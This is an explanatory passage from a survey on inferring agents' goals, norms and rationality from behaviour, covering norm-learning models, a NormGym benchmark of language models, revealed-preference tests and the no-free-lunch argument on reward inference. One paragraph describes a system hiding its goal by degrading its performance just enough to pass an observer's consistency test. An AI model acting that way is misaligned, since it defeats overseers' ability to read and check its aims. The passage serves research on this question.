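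Every participant saw both stories, but Tan and Ong assigned them at random to different sets of questions. Some judged how likely the norm and the desires were before anyone acted, or how likely people were to act in a certain way given a norm or a desire. Tan and Ong used these answers to set the models' probabilities. They then compared the models' conclusions with those of other participants, who judged how likely the norm and desires were after seeing what people did. The correlations were:

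| Model | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The fully connected model did best of the three in the litter story. The desire-mediation model did worst because it attributed the littering mostly to Avery's desire to litter, so its probability that the norm existed stayed too high. In the tray story, the desire-mediation model did best, and the fully connected model did no better than the version with only desires.

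The participants' other answers favour the fully connected model in both stories. Participants thought people were more likely to want to return a tray if there was a norm, which contradicts the joint-effect model. They also thought a norm made someone more likely to return the tray whatever that person wanted, which contradicts desire mediation. Tan and Ong suggest that participants understood norms so differently that the averages could not identify the right model for the tray story. Averaged across the two stories, the fully connected model scores only slightly higher than the joint-effect model, at 0.939 against 0.931.

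The direction of people's judgements is clearer. In both stories, they thought the norm less likely after someone broke it, and more likely again if someone else objected. The same happens in the grass example if we allow for some disobedience. Suppose that 90% of people go round the grass when there is a rule and 10% when there isn't, and keep the 1% prior. After four people go round, the odds favour a rule by 66 to 1. If a fifth person walks across, the odds fall to 7 to 1. If a bystander then complains, and such complaints are ten times as likely when there is a rule, the odds rise to 74 to 1, slightly higher than before the violation.

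Many participants were already sure that the norms existed, which made it hard to measure how much they learned from seeing someone comply. The experiment shows that people combine evidence from agents in different roles, but because each story had only one actor and one judge, it doesn't test how their confidence grows as more people make the same detour.

### Learning many norms at once

Real groups have many norms, and a newcomer has to learn them while pursuing its own goals. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, model this with norm-augmented Markov games. A Markov game has several agents whose actions together change the state, and each agent has its own reward function. Oldenburg and Tan add norms, each of which classifies an agent's behaviour so far as a violation (1) or not (0). An agent that cares about norms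 then maximises

ordinary reward − sum over possible norms of (probability of the norm × cost of violating it × 1 if the agent violates it, otherwise 0)

On the grid, suppose an agent would walk up to 5 extra steps to avoid breaking a rule it was certain of. If it is 60% sure that walking on the grass is forbidden, it would accept up to 3 extra steps, so it takes the two-step detour. If it is only 30% sure, it would accept up to 1.5, so it crosses the grass. Two agents with the same goal and the same respect for rules can therefore take different paths because they have seen different amounts of the group's behaviour. In most of Oldenburg and Tan's tests on watching others, learners used a simpler method and obeyed a norm once its probability reached 0.95.

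The learner assumes that everyone else knows the norms and mostly follows them. It uses inverse planning to update the probability of each possible norm, rather than each possible goal. Behaviour that reduces an agent's reward but complies with a norm is therefore evidence for that norm.

The researchers tested this in a simulated world where agents collected apples beside a river. Fewer apples grew as the river became dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as a ban on taking apples from others' land and an obligation for cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. The learner considered 68 possible norms and gave each a prior probability of 5%.

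After 300 steps, the learner had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real (about 4 of 13). That share had been 47% a quarter of the way through, so further observation helped the learner find real norms but also led it to accept more false ones.

Some of these errors came from what Oldenburg and Tan call accidentally fulfilled prohibitions. For example, the cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so nobody ever moved when it was that dirty, and the learner inferred that moving then was prohibited. The learner also accepted overlapping norms because it updated each one separately, so it couldn't reject a norm when another already explained the evidence.

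The learner made the opposite error with an obligation for farmers to pay their cleaners. A farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed. The learner took these failures as evidence against the norm and gave it an average probability of only 0.4. An observer who also doubted the norm would see no reason for the farmer to chase the cleaner.

Detours that leave an individual worse off can still benefit the group. When the experienced agents followed the five norms, the whole group earned more reward and fewer apple fields dried up. In another test, however, three learners began without established norms and tentatively obeyed possible ones. They converged on shared rules, many of which served no purpose. Agents in such a group could all keep making the same pointless detour because each took the others' behaviour as evidence that it was required.

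Norms also differed in how easily they passed to new agents. When inexperienced agents replaced those that died, a ban on overpicking apples survived even with lifespans of only 50 steps, but obligations did not reliably survive even with lifespans of 600. Each obligation applied to fewer agents, and uncertain agents kept changing which norms they obeyed, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through. An observer would then see only part of a required detour and could easily mistake it for a change of mind.

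### When irrelevant habits look like rules

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether language models can learn norms they could not have known beforehand, using 50 invented, arbitrary rules about where agents may go, when they may move, how they queue and who may use which seats or doors. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café with other agents, at least one of whom doesn't follow the norm. Anyone who breaks the norm immediately gets a red cross that everyone can see. The newcomer then keeps its final belief about the norm and completes new tasks in the café and in an unfamiliar place, such as a library.

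Li and colleagues arranged the tests so that the shortest path always broke the norm. A planner that took the shortest path completed every task but broke the norm every time, so it would be rated perfect on path length alone. The benchmark's main score, joint success, requires an agent to finish the task without any violations.

| Agent | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new place | Tasks completed in the café |
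|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Shortest-path planner | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when given the norm, so most of its failures came from not inferring the norm. The human figure covers only 25 of the norms and uses the best participant for each, so it shows that people can solve the tasks but not how well they usually do.

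The models' stated beliefs improved most after the models broke the norm themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. It saw others make 173 such moves without punishment but revised this belief only after its own next penalty. People reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both that and their own experience. The models' reliance on their own violations is a serious weakness when a model has to judge other agents' paths without taking part, because it then has no violations of its own to learn from.

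Li and colleagues also checked whether a model that found the right norm was merely copying the other agents. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as always using the same exit or pausing after every move. Departing from the habit carried no penalty. The model kept its perfect score on six norms but did worse on the other two, each of which forbade a particular door. In one of these, the others' pauses led it to infer rules about queueing and giving way instead of the ban on the door. It never named the habit as the norm, so it was not simply imitating the others. The test used only norms the model had already mastered, so irrelevant habits could do more harm where its understanding is weaker.

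Even without added habits, the models often inferred too many rules. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the rules in each model's final beliefs. It classed 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules as additions that the real norm neither stated nor implied, and another 29% as general advice from the task instructions. In one case, Claude Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bent to the left but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to avoid. An observer with those beliefs would excuse a long detour around an area open to everyone and treat the shortest path through it as breaking a rule.

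## What behaviour alone can and cannot rule out

An observer who can keep assuming extra rules, errands or false beliefs can explain any path without calling it wasteful. Some patterns of behaviour still fit no fixed goal, and economists have a test for detecting them. They developed it for shoppers, assuming that tastes stay the same while prices change from week to week.

### Choices that contradict each other

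The test is based on revealed preference, the idea that a choice shows what someone prefers among the available options. On the grid, the energy each step takes can limit the agent's options as prices limit a buyer's. Suppose the agent has 9 units of energy for each trip and wants to get as far east and north as it can, but the observer doesn't know how much the agent values one direction relative to the other.

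- On Monday, a step east costs 2 and a step north costs 1. The agent walks to (4,1), which uses 8 + 1 = 9 units.
- On Tuesday, a step east costs 1 and a step north costs 2. The agent walks to (1,4), which uses 1 + 8 = 9 units.

On Monday, the agent could have reached (1,4) with only 6 units and then gone further, so it must have preferred (4,1). On Tuesday, it could have reached (4,1) with only 6, so it must have preferred (1,4). It can't prefer each to the other, so no goal of this kind fits both trips.

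Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out the general test, which comes from a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. The observer looks for a utility u for each choice, and a positive number λ for how much an extra unit of budget would have been worth at the time. For every pair of choices k and s, these must satisfy

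u(s) − u(k) ≤ λ(k) × (cost of s at the prices of k − cost of k at the prices of k)

Some goal fits all the choices exactly when such numbers exist, and the numbers can be used to construct one. For the two trips, the inequalities are u(Tuesday) − u(Monday) ≤ −3λ(Monday) and u(Monday) − u(Tuesday) ≤ −3λ(Tuesday). Adding them gives zero on the left and a negative number on the right, so they have no solution.

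The reverse pattern would pass the test. If an agent with 6 units of energy went to (1,4) on Monday and (4,1) on Tuesday, it would not have had enough energy for the other trip on either day. One goal that fits these choices is to make the smaller of 2x + y and x + 2y as large as possible, where x is the distance east and y is the distance north.

The test does not need a list of candidate goals, which is a large advantage over methods that do. But it assumes that the agent has the same goal on both days and always wants to go further. An agent that would be equally happy at (4,1) or (1,4), and wants nothing beyond them, could make both of the original trips without contradicting itself. The test also needs at least two choices to compare, so Path 2 on its own would pass.

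### Measuring the inconsistency

One careless choice can make a long record fail, so economists also measure how badly it fails. Krishnamurthy describes several measures, which give different values for the same two trips:

| Measure | What it calculates | Value for the two trips |
|---|---|---|
| Houtman–Maks index | The largest share of choices that are consistent with each other | 1/2 |
| Afriat index | The largest share of every budget that the observer can count without finding a contradiction | 2/3 |
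| Varian index | The average share when each budget can have a different one | 5/6 |
| Minimal cost index | The cost of the comparisons the observer must ignore, as a share of total spending | 1/6 |

A consistent agent scores 1 on the first three and 0 on the last. The Afriat index, often called an efficiency index, is 2/3 here because each trip used 9 units when the alternative needed 6. The index resembles Masters and Sardina's rationality measure, but it compares the agent with its own other choices rather than with the best route to a listed goal.

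Measurement errors can also create a contradiction. To account for them, Krishnamurthy finds the smallest allowance that makes the inequalities solvable, which is 3 units for the two trips. The observer then calculates how often measurement error alone would require an allowance that large. This test limits how often a consistent agent fails, but an inconsistent agent can still pass by luck. The observer can catch more inconsistent agents by choosing prices that are more likely to expose a contradiction.

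Krishnamurthy's main application is a radar that tracks drones. The drones' manoeuvres act as prices, and the observer tests whether the radar's responses maximise some utility. The radar can also hide its goal by accepting slightly worse performance, so that its responses barely pass the test. The small loss of efficiency is then part of a plan that the observer doesn't know about. If several agents interact and each one's goal can depend on what the others do, the test may accept any behaviour.

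### Agents that don't look closely

An agent may also make wrong moves because looking carefully takes effort. Suppose again that a wall may block the way east from (3,0), so that going east is worth 10 if the way is clear and 0 if it is blocked, while going north is worth 6. This time the wall is there on half of all days, and the agent goes east on 80% of clear days and 30% of blocked ones. It makes many mistakes, but avoiding them might take more effort than the lost reward is worth.

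Krishnamurthy presents a two-part test for what economists call rationally inattentive agents. Gathering information takes effort, so the agent decides how much to gather and then takes the best action given what it has learned. The observer sees the true situation and the agent's action over a very large number of trials, but not what the agent noticed.

The first test checks whether the agent uses its information well. When this agent goes east, the way is clear 73% of the time, so going east is worth 7.3 on average, which is more than going north. When it goes north, the way is clear only 22% of the time, so going east would have been worth 2.2 on average. The agent passes because switching actions would not help in either case.

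The second part checks whether the agent directs its attention where it matters. This requires at least two environments where the rewards differ but a given level of attention takes the same effort. Suppose everything is worth ten times as much on some days, and that the agent could also be more careful, going east on 90% of clear days and 10% of blocked ones.

| Level of attention | Average value on ordinary days | Average value on high-stakes days |
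|---|---|---|
| Less careful | 6.7 | 67 |
| More careful | 7.5 | 75 |

Taking more care on ordinary days is optimal only if the extra care costs the agent at most 0.8. Taking less care on high-stakes days is optimal only if the extra care costs at least 8. No cost satisfies both conditions, so an agent that does both is suboptimal. An agent that takes less care on ordinary days and more on high-stakes days could be optimal, with an extra cost anywhere between 0.8 and 8.

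The observer in this example knows the rewards. Krishnamurthy's version also allows the observer to infer them, but the inequalities as written are satisfied by a reward of zero for everything, which makes all actions and all levels of attention equally good. The observer has to exclude such rewards before the test can rule anything out. Afriat's theorem excludes them by assuming that more is always better.

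### When any reward is allowed

Without such restrictions, every path is optimal for some reward. If every path has a total reward of zero, Path 2 is as good as any other. A less trivial reward gives 1 for each step the agent actually took and 0 for anything else. Path 2 then gets the maximum of 7, while walking straight to A gets only 3. This reward must depend on the time step, because the agent goes north from (3,1) on its first visit and south on its second.

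The observer might object that these rewards are absurd, and that the agent more plausibly wanted A and made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what it would take to justify this. They describe an agent by two things: a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each state, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's biases and errors, so that

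planner(reward function) = policy

where the policy is what the agent would do in every state. A planner-reward pair is compatible with the agent if it produces the agent's policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, which is far more than anyone could learn from one trajectory. Further observation of the agent therefore cannot help, and the observer's only task is to divide the policy into a planner and a reward.

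A no-free-lunch theorem shows that no method can infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour without assumptions. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it receives. The agent's behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

This matters to anyone acting on the agent's behalf. Suppose a helper can carry the agent to A or to B, and the agent values one at 1 and the other at −1, but the helper doesn't know which. If the helper chooses wrongly, the agent is 2 worse off than it could have been. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the loss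 at least half the worst possible loss.

Other ambiguities about rewards are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, and watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can distinguish between many of the remaining reward functions. Neither fact helps an observer who doesn't know how irrational the agent is.

### Why simplicity may not help

When two theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They construct three planner-reward pairs that are simple and compatible with any policy, but that nobody would accept as a description of a person.

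| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces the observed policy | 0 for everything | Nothing was at stake |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for others | Every step was the best available |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for others | Every step was the worst available |

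These "degenerate" pairs are simple because each needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy. All three degenerate pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity for a compatible pair.

For any pair of reward function and planner, including the one we would consider correct, we can reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that reverses it back, and the behaviour stays the same. An agent that wants to reach A and plans well therefore behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid A and always chooses the worst plan for doing so. The reversal makes the program only slightly longer, so the two descriptions have similar complexity even though they attribute opposite goals to the agent.

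The softmax model has the same symmetry, because changing the sign of both β and the values leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers exclude the reversed agent by assuming that β is positive, which they can't infer from the agent's behaviour.

The last step is the claim that the intended pair, the one that matches human judgements about rationality, is more complex than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. The intended pair would have to specify the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Nobody has found a simple way to get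 from behaviour to a reasonable planner and reward function, despite a long search.

These results also depend on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the intended pair has a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They also consider measures that penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but these don't remove the problem, because a planner that ignores its reward takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself.

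### Could the intended pair still be the simplest?

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The intended pair may be very complex and still be the simplest explanation of human behaviour, which is complex too. Perhaps the shortest program for someone's behaviour works by running a human planner on human desires. The degenerate pairs would then contain that program plus a few extra lines, and a search for the shortest pair would find the intended one first. On the grid, for example, "take a shortest route to A" is much shorter than a list of moves for every square.

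The argument might also prove too much, since the same reasoning would imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which most people would not accept. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions. They could replace both with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. This law need not be much longer than the real explanation, because it can be written as the real explanation plus an instruction to generate the list.

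One answer is that physicists mainly want to predict events, and simplicity can help with that. Simplicity can also help predict an agent's behaviour, but all compatible planner-reward pairs predict the same behaviour, and whether a path was a mistake depends on how one divides the behaviour between planner and reward. The comparison with physics still partly holds, because physicists also need to separate laws from starting conditions to work out what would have happened had things started differently.

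Another answer is that the intended pair contains more information than the degenerate pairs. One could use it to calculate how biased the agent is in every situation, whereas the degenerate pairs make the agent perfectly rational or perfectly irrational everywhere. If no short calculation can recover those biases from behaviour, the intended pair must be longer. But such a calculation may exist, since the failure to find one is evidence against it but doesn't rule it out.

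The reversed reward is harder to dismiss, although a small difference in length can matter. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit in its program. If the reversal adds 10 bits, the prior favours the original by about 1,000 to 1. However, the proof only limits the difference in length and doesn't establish which explanation is shorter. The reversed version could be shorter in a programming language designed around backwards planning.

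Armstrong and Mindermann have therefore shown that simplicity cannot guarantee the right answer, but not that it would give the wrong answer for people. Either way, simplicity offers little help in deciding whether the loop in Path 2 is a mistake. The agent may value a visit to (3,2) and plan perfectly, in which case the loop is intentional, or it may value only A and have a faulty planner that sends every route through (3,2). Both descriptions need the same coordinates and produce the same behaviour from every starting point.

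### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot confirm these assumptions, because they distinguish between planner-reward pairs that predict the same behaviour.

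One candidate is that people mean it when they express regret. Suppose the agent completes Path 2, walks on to A and says that it wishes it had gone straight there. The observer could explain this in several ways:

| Explanation | Was the loop a mistake? | If expressions of regret are truthful |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted the direct route, made a mistake and admitted it | Yes | Possible |
| It had an errand at (3,2) and lied to hide it | No | Ruled out |
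| It wanted the direct route, made a mistake and tried to hide its regret, but failed | Yes | Possible |

The assumption settles whether the loop was a mistake, but not whether the agent can accurately say what it wants. If the agent's statements match its efforts over many trips, simplicity gives some reason to favour the explanation that it is competent at both walking and speaking over the explanation that it has a separate fault in each.

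However, people sometimes feign regret or hide disappointment. A guest may apologise for something they would do again, and someone who dislikes a present may praise it to the relative who gave it. People can also regret the outcome of a good decision. If an agent takes a route with an 80% chance of being clear and meets a wall, it may wish it had gone another way, but that doesn't make its choice a poor one.

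The observer could add exceptions for politeness, deception and bad luck, but each exception needs its own justification. If the observer asks the agent whether it meant what it said, the same assumption is needed to trust the answer. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore still applies when the observer relies on expressed regret. Doing so replaces a broad assumption about how the agent plans with a narrower one about when to believe what it says, which people may find easier to assess.

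Looking inside the agent is another option. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's confident bet. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to her opponent and want to flatter him by losing. Either of these opposite goals can explain the call. If she wants the money, she might estimate her chances from the cards and call because she expects to win. If she wants to lose, she might judge by her opponent's confidence and call because she expects him to win.

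An observer who could read the player's decision procedure could tell the difference, but only if they also knew that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. If the player is human, the observer would have to work out what the player's brain activity represents.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

The observer has to assume something about the planner, and Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways in which a wrong assumption can distort what the observer infers. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew the opening hours may conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, an observer who doesn't allow for forgetting may conclude that they enjoy resetting it. An observer can also wrongly assume that an agent has some ability, then infer that the agent strongly prefers not to use it.

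To show the effect over time, Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone who has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. They compared an observer that assumed the person was rational apart from random noise with one that also allowed for the kind of hyperbolic discounting that led Alice to the doughnut stall. After six days of delay, the first observer was very confident the person didn't care about the task. When the person finally did it, this observer attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. The second observer never became confident that the person didn't care.

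Even an error in β alone can have a large effect. Take again an agent whose dislike of (3,0) is worth w steps, so that the direct route to A costs 6 + w and the way round costs 8. It goes round on 80% of its trips. With a softmax choice between the two routes,

log(0.8 / 0.2) = β × (w − 2)

so w = 2 + 1.39/β. The observer's estimate of w depends entirely on the assumed β:

| Assumed β | Inferred dislike of (3,0), in steps | Is going round worth it? |
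|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | Yes |
| 1 | 3.4 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | Yes |
| −1 | 0.6 | No |

Every row fits the observed choices perfectly. As β approaches zero, the estimated dislike grows without limit, because only a very strong dislike could make such a careless agent take the detour so often. If β is negative, the agent tends to choose the worse route, so the detour is a mistake.

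Changing the environment can rule out some explanations. Suppose new walls make the way round 4 steps longer than the direct route instead of 2, and the agent now goes round on 35% of its trips. Combining the two observations gives a β of about 1 and a dislike of 3.4 steps. With a β of −1 and a dislike of 0.6, the agent would have gone round on about 97% of trips, so the observer can reject that pair of values.

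The observer can do this only by assuming that the agent dislikes taking steps. An agent that enjoys every step, likes (3,0) and plans backwards would behave the same way as the observed agent in both environments. Varying the environment can correct a wrong value of β within the softmax model, but it cannot show that the model itself is right.

A model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about the agent's goal. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. An observer who thinks the person likes boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who understands the real goal but makes small errors about how the person pursues it could do worse, so choosing the model with the best predictions might lead to the wrong goal.

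### Is there a fact about whether an agent has a goal?

So far, the observer has assumed that the agent has a goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can objectively measure whether an agent has one. In their view, measures of goal-directedness show how well a particular model fits an agent, not a property the agent has independently of the model.

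Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which rates an agent as more goal-directed the better its actions can be predicted by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal. In a maze, a mouse that always moves towards cheese gets the highest score, and one that wanders at random gets the lowest. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if there is no cheese, every path is equally good, so wandering is optimal. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and draws the mouse in whichever way it goes.

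These cases resemble the constant reward and don't seriously threaten the measure. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent has no goal-directedness towards something it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this result, but reply that whether the mouse affects the outcome can depend on how the observer models the situation. They also discuss a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first measures an agent's capabilities, then compares its behaviour with the best it could do. This could distinguish an agent that doesn't want something from one that can't get it.

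Their stronger objection is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food. On the grid, an agent that walks from (0,0) to A may want to be at A, to be anywhere in column 6 or to get as far east as possible. All three goals explain the path equally well. Moving A or extending the grid could separate them, but the observer could then propose finer distinctions and would need to decide which ones matter.

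Suboptimal behaviour is also harder to identify when other agents are involved. If two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that heads away from the cheese might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell. Methods for analysing such situations exist, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes the measurement difficult, but it doesn't show that there is nothing objective to measure.

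Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside an agent will reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks can pursue the same goal in so many different ways that their weights don't identify it, though they acknowledge that the choice of classifier might explain the failure. The experiment also used raw weights, so it provides little evidence about methods that examine a network's activity while it runs. Okcu and colleagues used such activity to estimate a language model's beliefs, with partial success.

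Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations. Researchers can then see whether behaviour persists when conditions change, without first deciding what the agent's goal is. On the grid, they could put a wall across the agent's usual route and see whether it finds another way to the same place. But the simulation has to resemble the situations the agent will meet, which is hard to ensure for AI systems because people keep finding new uses for them.

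They accept that existing measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions. For a path on the grid, those assumptions include the candidate goals, the costs and the model of planning.
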